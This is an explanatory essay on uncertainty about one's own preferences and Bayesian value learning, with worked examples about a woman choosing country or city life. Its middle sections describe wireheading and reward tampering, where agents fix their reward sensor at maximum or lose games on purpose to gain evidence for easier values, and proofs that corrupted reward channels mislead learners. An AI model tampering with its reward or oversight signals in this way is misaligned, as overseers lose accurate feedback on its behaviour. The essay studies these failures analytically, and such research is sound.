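# Uncertainty about one's own preferences, and what it means for learning human values

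## What does it mean to be unsure of one's own preferences?

An agent, human or artificial, has preference uncertainty when it does not fully know what it values. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all modelled this, often by treating the agent's values as an unknown quantity and using evidence to narrow it down.

Suppose Mara could find work in either the country or the city, but does not know where she would rather live. Let θ (theta) be how much more she would value a year in the country than a year in the city. If θ is positive, the country suits her better by her own standards. If it is negative, the city does, and if it is close to zero, the choice hardly matters. Mara does not know θ, but she can estimate it from some childhood summers on a farm, several years in a city flat, and her friends' opinions.

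In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the state of the world, from axiological uncertainty, which concerns the nature, content or scope of one's own values. Standard decision theory handles the first but takes the agent's values as fixed, so it offers little help to someone who is unsure of their own preferences.

Some philosophers doubt that Mara's difficulty is possible. According to *Radical Evaluative Ignorance* (2016), there is wide agreement that people can be ignorant of their past and future preferences, but not everyone accepts that they can be ignorant of their present ones. In *Types of Uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) describe a view they call Ethical Subjectivism, which would explain this doubt. On this view, an outcome is valuable to Mara only because, and only to the extent that, she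 wants it. It then makes little sense to ask what value she should put on it, because there is nothing for her to get wrong.

People often talk, however, as if they can be wrong about their own values. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects familiar remarks from people who thought they wanted something but found it dull when they tried it, or who pursued a goal for years and now attribute it to a social script. These people are reporting beliefs about their values, and those beliefs can be false. How people talk is only weak evidence about how their minds work, but it is enough to make the model worth building. The essay also distinguishes values from what people say they prefer, what their choices reveal and how good they feel at the moment. Each of these is evidence about θ, but each can mislead.

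### Four ways of not knowing

Mara may be unsure simply because she lacks facts, and a fuller description would resolve this kind of doubt. She may not know how dark the lane gets in December, whether the internet connection is reliable, or whether she would have any neighbours her own age. Bradley and Drechsler give the example of a lottery for the latest Porsche, where the entrant does not know how fast, safe or comfortable the car is.

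Alternatively, Mara may have all the facts and still not know how much she values quiet relative to having friends ten minutes away. Bradley and Drechsler call this pure value uncertainty. In their example, a buyer knows every specification of the newest Porsche and the newest Ferrari but cannot say whether speed matters more than safety or comfort. In Mara's case, θ is a definite number that she does not yet know.

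θ may also change over time. Mara could have a strongly negative θ at twenty-five and a positive one at forty-five without being mistaken at either age. *Value uncertainty* treats uncertainty about a person's future values as a separate category, and some of the causes it lists, such as hormone levels or nearing the end of life, have little to do with learning. The choice itself can also change θ. Bradley and Drechsler imagine someone deciding between the violin and fencing, who will come to appreciate whichever skills she takes up. Similarly, a year of keeping hens might lead Mara to like it, and it would be odd to say that she had liked it all along.

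Finally, there may be no θ to find. Bradley and Drechsler doubt that people wondering whether to help a friend or look after their own interests have a ready-made set of preferences to discover. London and Mohseni trace a related idea to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who said that someone might fail to reconcile her values either because she ran out of time or because there is no single correct rate of exchange between them. Only in the first case has she missed an answer. *Value uncertainty* describes Dana, who cares about maximising welfare and also about respecting people's rights absolutely. She holds both values, so she would misread her own situation if she tried to discover which one she "really" holds. Mara might want both solitude and company in the same way, and then even a carefully constructed probability distribution over θ would misdescribe her.

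These conditions look much alike to an observer, and a person in any of them might answer the same question differently from one month to the next.

### Why facts and values blur

Suppose Mara rents a cottage in the country for November and hates it. She may have learned that country evenings are longer and emptier than she had pictured, or that she values solitude less than she had supposed. Her bad month is consistent with either explanation. A commenter on *We Don't Know Our Own Values* holds that the first kind of explanation is always correct, so a person who tries something and is disappointed has learned only about the thing she tried, not about her values.

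Uncertainty about one's own preferences can be hard to separate from uncertainty about facts. *Value uncertainty* mentions Alan, who won't eat refried beans because of how they look but would change his mind if he tasted them. His first mouthful would teach him at once what the beans taste like and that he likes the taste, and nothing in the experience would separate the two for him.

There is also a formal reason why uncertainty about preferences is hard to separate from uncertainty about facts. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent for which eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if it was the other way around. This agent has a reason to read political history. We can describe it as unsure which of two utility functions is correct, or as having one utility function and being unsure which world it lives in. We can redescribe Mara's uncertainty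 in the same way, by changing "I don't know how much I value quiet" to "I don't know which sort of person I am". If the probabilities and utilities stay the same, every option has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so none of her choices could show which one is right.

Writing θ at all therefore assumes that whatever fixes Mara's preferences is a fact about her, like her height but harder to measure. Bradley and Drechsler find this plausible for car buyers, who may need to experiment to find out how they weigh speed against safety, but much less plausible for the friend and the violin. They also warn that turning doubts about value into doubts about fact tends to make the doubts worse. Questions about what is truly valuable are harder to settle than questions about cars, so an agent who treats them as questions of fact may be unable to assign precise probabilities to the answers.

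London and Mohseni deny that learning about values reduces to learning about facts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and see the dispute as zero-sum, until they work out that one mainly wants the seeds and the other the rind. The example illustrates reflection well, but a sceptic could reply that the pair only noticed a way of dividing the fruit that they had overlooked. London and Mohseni's formal argument is that extra factual information can leave a player in a game worse off, whereas refining one's values typically helps in their model.

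A rough practical test is to describe the options to someone in as much detail as possible. Any hesitation that remains is about values. The test works better for choosing a car than a cottage, because no description fully conveys what a cottage is like in February. Researchers also can't count on people to make this kind of distinction unprompted. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* describes an experiment in which participants choose between lotteries and rate how certain they are about their decision. They must first pass a comprehension check, which asks whether the question is about the decision being their best one, given their preferences and information, or about their chance of receiving the money.

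Doubt about values also has to be the kind that some observation could reduce. *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of a coin that someone flips inside a sealed box and then blows up. An agent whose utility function depends on that coin will never learn how it landed, and from then on it behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed, certain utility function. If nothing Mara could ever see, feel or hear had any bearing on θ, she might as well act on the average of her guesses.

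### The notation

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent values more. For Mara, with the city set at zero:

u(city) = 0, u(country) = θ

Only the difference in utility matters, so setting one option's utility to zero loses nothing. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) defines a utility function by the condition that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Any change of scale that keeps the order of the utilities therefore keeps every preference, and θ = 1 and θ = 100 describe the same ranking for Mara. The size of θ becomes meaningful only when we consider gambles or noisy choices.

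θ is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that people infer from what it helps to explain. With o for an observation, such as a pleasant week, a decision or an answer to a question:

θ → o

Read the arrow as "helps to produce". Nobody sees the left-hand side, and that includes Mara.

The observation model, or likelihood, gives the probability of each possible piece of evidence for a given value of θ:

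p(o | θ)

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose θ is either 1 or −1. With illustrative figures, a week on a farm is pleasant with probability 0.8 if θ = 1 and still 0.4 if θ = −1, because many city people enjoy a farm holiday.

The prior is what Mara believes before the week:

p(θ)

Let her put 0.5 on each value. The posterior is what she believes afterwards:

p(θ | o)

Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

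p(θ | o) = p(o | θ) × p(θ) / p(o)

The formula multiplies each value's prior probability by how well that value predicted the evidence, then divides by p(o) so that the results add up to one. Here p(o), the overall probability of a pleasant week, is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the week goes well, Mara's probability that θ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, though she may feel more certain than that on the train home. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the same formula for an agent whose observations are its felt rewards.

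Choices need an observation model of their own, and the usual one is the logistic choice model:

P(Mara chooses the country | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βθ))

The larger the country's advantage, the more often she picks it. The positive number β sets how reliably she follows her preference. With β = 1, she picks the country 50% of the time when θ = 0, 73% when θ = 1 and 95% when θ = 3. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, this form comes from adding random noise to each option's utility and assuming the chooser picks the option with the higher total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, the result is the logistic model, and its version for pairwise comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two options, each gets a probability in proportion to e raised to β times its utility, a rule called softmax.

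### Two learners

Two different parties might want to know θ. One is Mara. After t observations her belief is

b(θ) = p(θ | o₁, …, oₜ)

and those observations include how things felt to her. The other is an observer, who might be her sister, an estate agent or a piece of software that recommends places to live. The observer has only what Mara says and does, which we can write as a₁ to aₜ, and so arrives at

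p(θ | a₁, …, aₜ)

The observer doesn't experience Mara's week on the farm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this gap with a human who receives rewards and learns from them, and a robot that sees only which options the human picks.

Much of the technical work is about an observer's uncertainty over a person's preferences, and it usually assumes that the person already knows them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a learner puts a prior over a person's hidden utility function and updates it on eight stated preferences. The learner can never recover that function exactly, because other functions would produce the same preferences. The person's taste, however, is already complete and generates her answers.

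*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows agents to be wrong about the world and to discount the future inconsistently, so the observer has to infer their beliefs and preferences together. *Value uncertainty* shows why with the example of a man who keeps smoking. He may value cigarettes more than extra years of life, or he may not know that they are harmful. Yet even these agents choose according to a utility function they already have.

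Chan and colleagues state the standard assumption that people act noisily optimally on stationary preferences and know the value of the actions open to them. The logistic formula makes this assumption because the true θ is in the exponent, so Mara's choices depend on it directly and she has nothing to learn about it. Noise also models ignorance poorly. Random errors tend to average out over many choices, but if Mara is wrong about θ, her choices will be biased in the same direction until she learns more. A model of someone still learning would replace θ in the exponent with her current estimate, the average of θ under b.

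The assumption fails more strangely when Mara applies it to her own choices. *How to model uncertainty about preferences* describes an agent torn between two utility functions that takes the action with the higher expected utility, then treats that action as decisive evidence for the function that favours it, so a single choice makes it certain. The logistic model only slows this down. Suppose Mara is 60% sure that θ = 1 rather than −1, chooses the country, and treats the choice as if someone who knew θ had made it. With β = 1, she is now 80% sure. If she makes the same choice again, she reaches 92%, even though she has done nothing but make two decisions.

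This is a mistake because Mara's choice came from b, which she already had. Given b, the choice was equally probable under every value of θ, so its probability cancels in Bayes' rule. She learns something from it only if a feeling she had not taken into account, such as an unexpected reluctance to sign the lease, influenced the decision. The observer can learn a good deal from her choice because he did not know b beforehand, but he learns mostly about what Mara currently thinks θ is.

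## How can an agent treat its own values as something to infer?

Mara learns almost nothing about θ from her choices, because they come from what she already believes about it. She needs other evidence, and the obvious source is how things feel. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) propose more generally that a reward signal, the momentary sense of good or bad that a brain produces, is evidence about a person's values, much as a footprint is evidence of an animal.

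### Learning and learning about

The proposal starts by distinguishing learning from learning about something. An adaptive system learns when its behaviour comes to fit its surroundings. A scientist learns about something by forming an internal picture of it and continually correcting that picture. Suppose that after her miserable November in the cottage, Mara stops looking at country listings. She has learned, as a cat learns to stay off a hot stove. If she instead concludes that she values company more than she had supposed, she has learned about her values, and she can use that conclusion in other decisions, such as whether to live alone.

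Wentworth and Lorell think that people do learn about their values, and that this solves two puzzles together. The first is where the evidence could come from. An agent could pursue any values in any world, so facts about the world don't seem to determine what it should pursue, a problem philosophers call the is–ought gap. The second is what reward signals are for, since brains clearly have something like them, and they clearly aren't the person's values. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, reward signals provide the missing evidence, because a feeling is a fact the agent can observe and is partly caused by what the agent values.

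The main example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A diner who doesn't know what they are enjoys the taste and raises her estimate of how much she values the dish. Someone tells her what she is eating, she pictures squirming larvae, and her disgust lowers the estimate. Someone else tells her that escamoles are very healthy. She feels nothing in particular, but she already believes that she values health, so she raises her estimate to the extent that she trusts the speaker. Later she reflects that she would recoil from any insect in her mouth, decides that her disgust was a poor guide, and partly reverses the reduction it caused.

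The remark about health matters because no feeling accompanies it. A learner that could only adjust to its own reward signals would have no signal to learn from here, but someone with beliefs about her values can connect this belief to everything else she believes.

The proposal closes the is–ought gap less completely than the essay's title suggests. A pleasant taste is evidence about θ only given an observation model, p(o | θ), and the taste alone can't provide that model. Even with a model, the diner learns what she values, but not whether she ought to value it.

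### The evidentialist decision process

De Font-Reaulx expresses the same idea in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. There, an agent in state s takes an action a, arrives in a new state s′ and receives a number r, the reward. The ideal agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, usually counting later ones for less. The agent learns from r which states lead to good things, and r is also what it is trying to get. This framework assumes the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list this hypothesis among three dogmas of the field.

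De Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in people serves as both the teaching signal and the target. The innate signals from food, sex and injury are simple enough to teach with. But if they were also the target, science and love would merely be means of getting them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. The goals people acquire, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture or seeing their children flourish, look much more like targets. But they are too sophisticated to serve as a built-in teaching signal, and people presumably acquire them by learning, which already requires a target.

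His answer is to separate the reward signals an agent learns from and the hidden quantity it learns about, which he calls basic value. He compares this with sight, where the brain uses light on the retina to update its estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object rather than the retina. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, so it need not match anything outside the mind. His example is Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

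Formally, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step the agent can take:

u_θ(s, a, s′)

The agent never sees θ. After each step it receives an observation, with a probability that depends on θ, on what the agent did and on where it ended up:

P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

It keeps a belief b(θ), updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses as if each step were worth the average over that belief:

Σ_θ b(θ) × u_θ(s, a, s′)

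After her good week on the farm, Mara assigned a probability of 0.67 to θ = 1 and 0.33 to θ = −1. The expected value of a year in the country is therefore 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × (−1), or about 0.33, compared with 0 for the city, so she should lean towards the country. Before that week, both options had an expected value of 0.

The agent has to average each option's worth over the possible values of θ before it chooses. If Mara knew θ, she would pick the country when θ = 1, which would be worth 1, and the city when θ = −1, which would be worth 0. At even odds these average to 0.5, but no option open to her before the farm week is worth 0.5, because she can't yet match her choice to θ.

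Ordinary reinforcement learning is what remains of this model when the observation is the basic value itself:

o = r = u_θ(s, a, s′)

In a forum comment posted as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx describes it as the case where the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows that it is. The agent may still not know where its actions lead, but it learns exactly what a step is worth from a single visit. If the pleasantness of an evening in the country were the same thing as its value, Mara would only need to count her pleasant evenings.

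### When a simpler learner gets the right answer

Keeping a probability for every possible set of values is a great deal of work, and few people would claim to do it. De Font-Reaulx points out that an agent can sometimes manage without it. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in the field, stores one number V(s) for each state, an estimate of how much value will follow from being there. After each step the learner computes its error:

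δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

It then moves V(s) in the direction of δ. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, for which r = 1. At first the sound predicts nothing, so δ is 1 and the value of the sound goes up. Neuroscientists take this seriously as a model of the brain because the activity of dopamine neurons seems to encode something like δ.

Now put the observation o where the formula has r. The stored values still converge to the right ones for the true θ if the signal is correct on average at every step:

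average of o, given s, a and s′ = u_θ(s, a, s′)

The proof also holds only if the learner keeps a separate entry for each state. If the signals are noisy, the learner has to move V(s) by only a fraction of δ and shrink that fraction over time, or V(s) will keep jumping towards the latest signal.

Suppose that each evening in the country is really worth 1 to Mara, but her mood adds or subtracts 2 at random. A single evening feels like 3 or −1, so she learns very little from it. The average of a hundred evenings will typically fall within about 0.2 of the true value. This works even if she has no beliefs about θ, because the errors mostly cancel out.

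Errors in the signal don't cancel out if they are always in the same direction. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent that values healthy eating but receives a signal that tracks sugar. If a doughnut is worth −1 to this agent but feels like 1, then after a hundred doughnuts its estimate of their value will be extremely precise but wrong, and eating more won't correct it.

A Bayesian agent can avoid this mistake if its observation model already allows for sugar being pleasant whether or not the agent values it. The pleasure of the doughnut then hardly changes b(θ), and a label giving the calorie count can change it more. If the model treats pleasure as a fair measure of value, the Bayesian agent also becomes very confident in the wrong conclusion. De Font-Reaulx therefore claims that beliefs will converge on the true θ only when the model is well specified and the evidence isn't systematically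 misleading. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the signal is the target. The evidentialist version instead assumes that the agent knows roughly how its signals relate to its values.

### Explaining away the disgust

The diner's second thoughts about her disgust are an example of explaining away, in which the evidence for one cause weakens when another cause of the same observation turns up. If the pavement is wet, it has probably rained, but rain becomes less likely once someone mentions that the sprinkler ran all night. According to Wentworth and Lorell, their model predicts that people's thinking about their values will show this pattern. If reward is evidence, updating on it should work like updating on other evidence.

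As an illustration, suppose that before the diner, Mara, hears about the larvae, she thinks it 50% likely that she values the dish and 20% likely that she has a hardwired aversion to insects in the mouth. She treats these two possibilities as independent. The table gives the probability that the thought of larvae disgusts her in each case.

| | No aversion | Aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Values the dish | 0.1 | 0.9 |
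| Does not value the dish | 0.8 | 0.95 |

Mara feels disgusted. The probability that she values the dish and feels disgust is

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.13

and the probability that she doesn't value it and feels disgust is

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.415

Her new probability of valuing the dish is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.415), or 0.24. The disgust has cut it by about half.

She then learns that she does have the aversion, perhaps by remembering that she once refused to touch roast crickets or flinched at a plastic beetle in a salad. Only the right-hand column now applies. The even prior cancels, so the probability that she values the dish is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95), or 0.49, close to the 0.5 she started with. With the aversion, she would have felt disgust nearly as often whether she valued the dish or not, so the disgust is almost no evidence either way. If she had learned instead that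 she had no aversion, the probability would have been 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 0.11.

The diner in the essay reverses only part of her reduction, which would fit a milder aversion. If someone who has the aversion and values the dish feels disgust 60% of the time, and the other figures stay the same, learning of the aversion raises the probability that she values the dish to 0.39.

The recovery depends on Mara having separate evidence of the aversion. The disgust alone raises the probability of the aversion only from 0.20 to 0.34, and the figure of 0.24 already accounts for this. If she dismisses the feeling as "just instinct" without separate evidence, she counts the same possibility twice. This mistake is tempting because almost any unwelcome feeling could have a cause other than one's values.

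### Why not seize the signal?

Tampering with one's own reward, which researchers call wireheading, is an extreme case of the same thing. Suppose Mara could take a pill that makes any evening feel wonderful. An agent whose target is the feeling should take it. If Mara's target is basic value, she has little reason to, because she knows the pill causes the feeling. She would have a wonderful evening on the pill whether θ = 1 or θ = −1, so the evening wouldn't change her belief about θ. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent whose target is basic value doesn't wirehead, since it would be manufacturing misleading evidence about that target.

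Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already formally modeled such an agent and found a problem. Their example is a chess program. A judge looks at the true state of the world and issues an honest reward, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program receives this reward through a sensor that it can alter, so the reward it sees may differ from the one the judge issued. An ordinary reinforcement learner that is intelligent enough will stop playing chess and set the sensor to 1.

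A value reinforcement learner uses the reward to infer which utility function is the true one, and judges states by that function. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent can still choose to tamper with its sensor if it takes the sensor's readings at face value. In their example, the agent is playing a game and considers two utility functions. The first, with probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second, with probability 1/3, assigns 1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose and fix the sensor at 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent expects to become certain that it values losing. It scores this plan at 1 and a neutral position at 0, so it chooses the plan, which produces evidence for values that are easier to satisfy. In general, this agent ranks every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

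Their remedy uses the fact that the agent makes two separate predictions of its reward. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r in state s, whatever the reason. C(r | s) is the probability that state s really is worth r, given the agent's current beliefs about its utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state to which the action might lead:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

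With the sensor fixed at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 for losing, while C assigns it 1/3, so the agent may not take this action. With the remaining actions, the agent can't expect to shift its beliefs about its values in any particular direction. It can still learn from what it sees, just as someone can discover milk by opening the fridge, even though deciding to open it is no evidence of milk. Everitt and Hutter compare tampering to opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

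Under this constraint the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states s and utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, whatever the sensor shows, and the agent prefers not to lose.

A small simulation combined five conditions of the world with four of the sensor, giving 20 states. The ordinary learner always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at its maximum. The constrained agent inferred a probability for each of ten utility functions from two states where the sensor was known to be accurate. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor. The simulation is a toy, and the theorem is also simplified, since it covers an agent that acts once and gets one reward. The theorem shows only that the constraint removes the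 agent's incentive to tamper with its sensor. The agent could still damage the sensor by accident, or someone else could damage it on purpose.

Mara's observation model includes the pill, so she resists it without any such constraint. Everitt and Hutter agree that an agent which knew how each state distorts its reward could pursue the undistorted reward directly, and that this would probably solve the problem. They doubt that a designer could write a model of these distortions for a machine whose internal states nobody can read. De Font-Reaulx's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that recognises its own tampering, but an agent that only treats reward as evidence may still tamper with that evidence.

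### What the values are about

Everitt and Hutter's agent values states of the world, so we need to say what a state is for someone like Mara. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that it can't be a pattern of light and sound, because people care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about the true condition of these things. If Mara wants her neighbours to be fond of her, she doesn't get what she wants if they smile warmly but secretly dislike her, even if she never finds out. She may also want an old friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, though she will never find out whether he is.

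So the s in u_θ(s, a, s′) is usually hidden too. θ fixes how much Mara values being liked, and s includes whether her neighbours like her. She has to average over both. *The Pointers Problem* adds that to do this, an agent only has to work out how its total utility changes with the things its actions affect, not its whole utility function. This is how people can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think about.

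Having two hidden quantities changes how Mara should interpret her feelings, because they depend on what she believes is happening. Suppose she spends a happy month in the village and then overhears that the neighbours were only being polite. Her happiness was poor evidence that the village suited her, but it is still good evidence that she values being liked, because it came from believing that people liked her. If she only subtracted the month from the country's score, as the simple learner does, she would lose that evidence about her values.

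Some of the things people value may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to imagine that they are. Her utility function takes as input a variable in her picture of the world that corresponds to nothing outside it. Wentworth calls talk of "actually satisfying" such a value a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. It is easier to find what the concept of a tree refers to, because a mind with a very different picture of the world could still notice the pattern that recurs wherever there is a tree. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to work out which real things, if any, someone's concepts refer to.

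Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a person's values lie partly in how she divides up the possibilities, not only in the worth she assigns to actions and outcomes. If Mara has never distinguished solitude from boredom, no value of θ can rank one above the other. She might learn the distinction from a friend or a difficult winter before she has any evidence about which she prefers.

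Hidden states also make the inference harder. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents whose reward depends on a state they can't observe, and finds that the problem is unlearnable in general, even assuming there are no irreversible traps. Such an agent needs further assumptions about how its observations relate to what it cares about.

### A corrupted signal or a real value?

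When Mara attributed her disgust to a hardwired aversion, she assumed that the aversion wasn't itself one of her values. But perhaps she does value not eating insects, and her disgust was accurate evidence of that. Readers pressed Wentworth and Lorell on this point. Lorell rephrased the underlying question for one of them: what do the values in this model correspond to in the world?

The discussion beneath their follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, illustrates the difficulty. Some people who take a drug describe it as awesome and plan to take it again, while others describe the same rush as an intrusion on what they really want. One commenter imagines taking an allergy pill that makes him drowsy. At first the drowsiness gets in the way of his work, but a few hours later he no longer cares about the work and just wants to sleep. At some point he stopped treating the drowsiness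 as interference and adopted it as his own wish, but nothing in the signal itself shows when this happened.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of the objection. In their model every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. Take any hypothesis about the true rewards and the corruption. Now replace each true reward r with 1 − r, and change the corruption so that it undoes the swap. The new hypothesis reverses everything the agent values and predicts exactly the same observations. In Bayes' rule the likelihoods cancel:

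b(θ) / b(θ reversed) stays at its prior value for ever

If every pattern of corruption is possible, no strategy can do much better than another in the worst case. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best it could have done, and shows that every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads maximum. The robot might suspect the shower of corrupting its reward, but for all it can tell, the reward for baking cakes is corrupt and the shower is as good as it seems.

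Even rare corruption can mislead an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which only two states are corrupt, rewards are plentiful and the agent can move freely. The agent may still settle permanently in the worst state, because it can't distinguish a corrupt state that looks excellent from one that is excellent. With ten risky states, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step, so they conclude that treating reward as evidence is not fail-safe. They designed these environments to produce a worst case, so the result is little evidence of how often such an agent would go wrong in ordinary life.

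In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell reply with the example of a television showing an unfamiliar object, the squirgle, which a piece of code generated and which exists nowhere else. Viewers can still learn about the squirgle. If they notice a scratch on it, they can predict that the scratch will be there in the next shot. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that treating the images as pictures of one object describes them compactly. If half the screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the television has broken, because they know that televisions fail this way and squirgles had never had this effect before.

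Values, they claim, are like the squirgle, and reward signals are the screen. A person has values to the extent that her many reward signals have a compact description as the output of one consistent way of valuing things. She should put a drug rush down to interference because drugs are a well-known way of disturbing the signal, and because the alternative is that her values suddenly became something quite different. They concede that this is an empirical claim. Somebody's signals might not compress in this way, and then the sceptic would be right about that person. (Whether a person's values are there to find at all is a larger question than this one.)

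The same test handles a counterexample from the comments. Rats normally find very salty water unpleasant, but rats starved of salt find it rewarding. A commenter finds it more illuminating to say that the rats valued a stable body all along than to say that they switched from hating salt to valuing it. The reply is that the constant value is the real one if it describes both reactions more compactly than two successive values do.

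Compression rules out many contrived hypotheses. It is less effective against the reversed hypothesis of Everitt and colleagues, because "every signal means its opposite" is only a few words longer than "every signal is honest". It also does little to settle the drug case, because "she values peace of mind, and the drug counterfeits it" is about as short as "she values peace of mind, and the drug provides it". People can agree on every feeling she has ever had and still disagree about which description is right. They start from different views of what counts as interference, so they disagree about the prior and the observation model. A latent variable can be useful without being fully determined by data. Even a Bayesian who knew the speed of every molecule in a box of gas would be slightly unsure of its temperature. That doubt is tiny, whereas the data may not help at all in deciding between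 the two accounts of the drug.

The objection therefore holds for an agent that has only its own momentary rewards to go on, but most agents have other evidence too. Everitt and colleagues observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a state is only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a corrupt state that seems excellent while it is there. They consider agents that can also learn about a state without being in it, through other people's stories, careful human evaluations, or the behaviour of someone who knows the true rewards, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

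Their smallest example has two states, at most one of which is a corrupt vantage point. If the agent can see each state's reward only from that state, and sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, three of the four pairs of true rewards are still possible. If it can see both rewards from both states, and the two views agree, only one pair is possible, because any other would require both vantage points to be corrupt. More generally, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a vantage point known to be safe or from more than 2q vantage points, where q is the largest number that could be corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer.

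Someone who wants to know what the drug is worth to her can therefore ask herself during the rush, again the next morning and again after a month without it. If at most one of these states misleads her, at least two of her answers will agree, and she can rely on those. This is sensible, and many people do it without knowing the theorem, but it only works if the corruption depends on the state she is in when she judges. Some influences are present in every state. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagines being born among people with a puritan work ethic and growing up to feel good whenever he does dutiful work. He would probably judge an idle afternoon the same way at the office, at the beach and sick in bed, so he couldn't learn from a majority vote among the three whether the judgment was his own or came from his upbringing.

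## How much can a few observations reveal?

If Mara's upbringing pushed all her feelings in the same direction, no number of visits to the country would correct the error. But if her feelings are only noisy, so that some visits go better than they should and others worse, with no tendency either way, she can learn something about θ from a few visits. With some assumptions, she can calculate how much.

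### Three visits

Suppose Mara's prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). She leans neither way and would be surprised if θ were above 2 or below −2. Each visit feels like θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is larger than the differences she expects because, over a weekend, the weather and the company can easily matter more than the place.

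If a visit feels like o, Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

p(θ | o) ∝ e^(−θ²/2) × e^(−(o − θ)²/8)

Adding the exponents and completing the square gives another bell curve:

p(θ | o) ∝ e^(−(θ − 0.2o)²/1.6)

After one observation, o, the posterior distribution of θ has mean 0.2 × o and variance 0.8. If Mara's first visit feels like +2, her estimate of θ rises from 0 to 0.40, and the probability that θ is above 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

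The rule for several visits is simplest in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1, each visit adds 1/4, and the new mean weights each source by its precision:

precision after n visits = 1 + n/4

mean after n visits = (n/4 × average visit) / (1 + n/4)

The table shows what happens if the visits average +2.

| Visits | Mean of θ | Standard deviation | Probability that θ is above 0 |
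|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

Mara's prior has as much weight as four visits, so one lovely weekend moves her estimate only a fifth of the way from 0 to 2. After three such weekends, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that the city suits her better.

The standard deviation falls at the same rate however the visits go. Three visits that averaged 0 would also bring it down to 0.76. Mara would then know more about the size of θ but still have no idea of its sign. The sign would matter less, though, because θ would probably be small.

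### Three answers

Suppose Mara's sister is the learner. She can't feel the visits, so on three occasions she asks Mara whether she would rather live in the country or the city. She assumes that Mara knows θ and answers noisily, and that θ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. With β = 1, the logistic choice model gives the answer "country" a probability of 0.73 if θ = 1 and 0.27 if θ = −1.

One "country" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of θ = 1 by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which raises the sister's probability that θ = 1 from 0.50 to 0.73. Three in a row multiply the odds by about 20, which raises it from 0.50 to 0.95. If Mara says "country" twice and "city" once, the "city" cancels one "country" and the probability is 0.73. The order of the answers doesn't matter.

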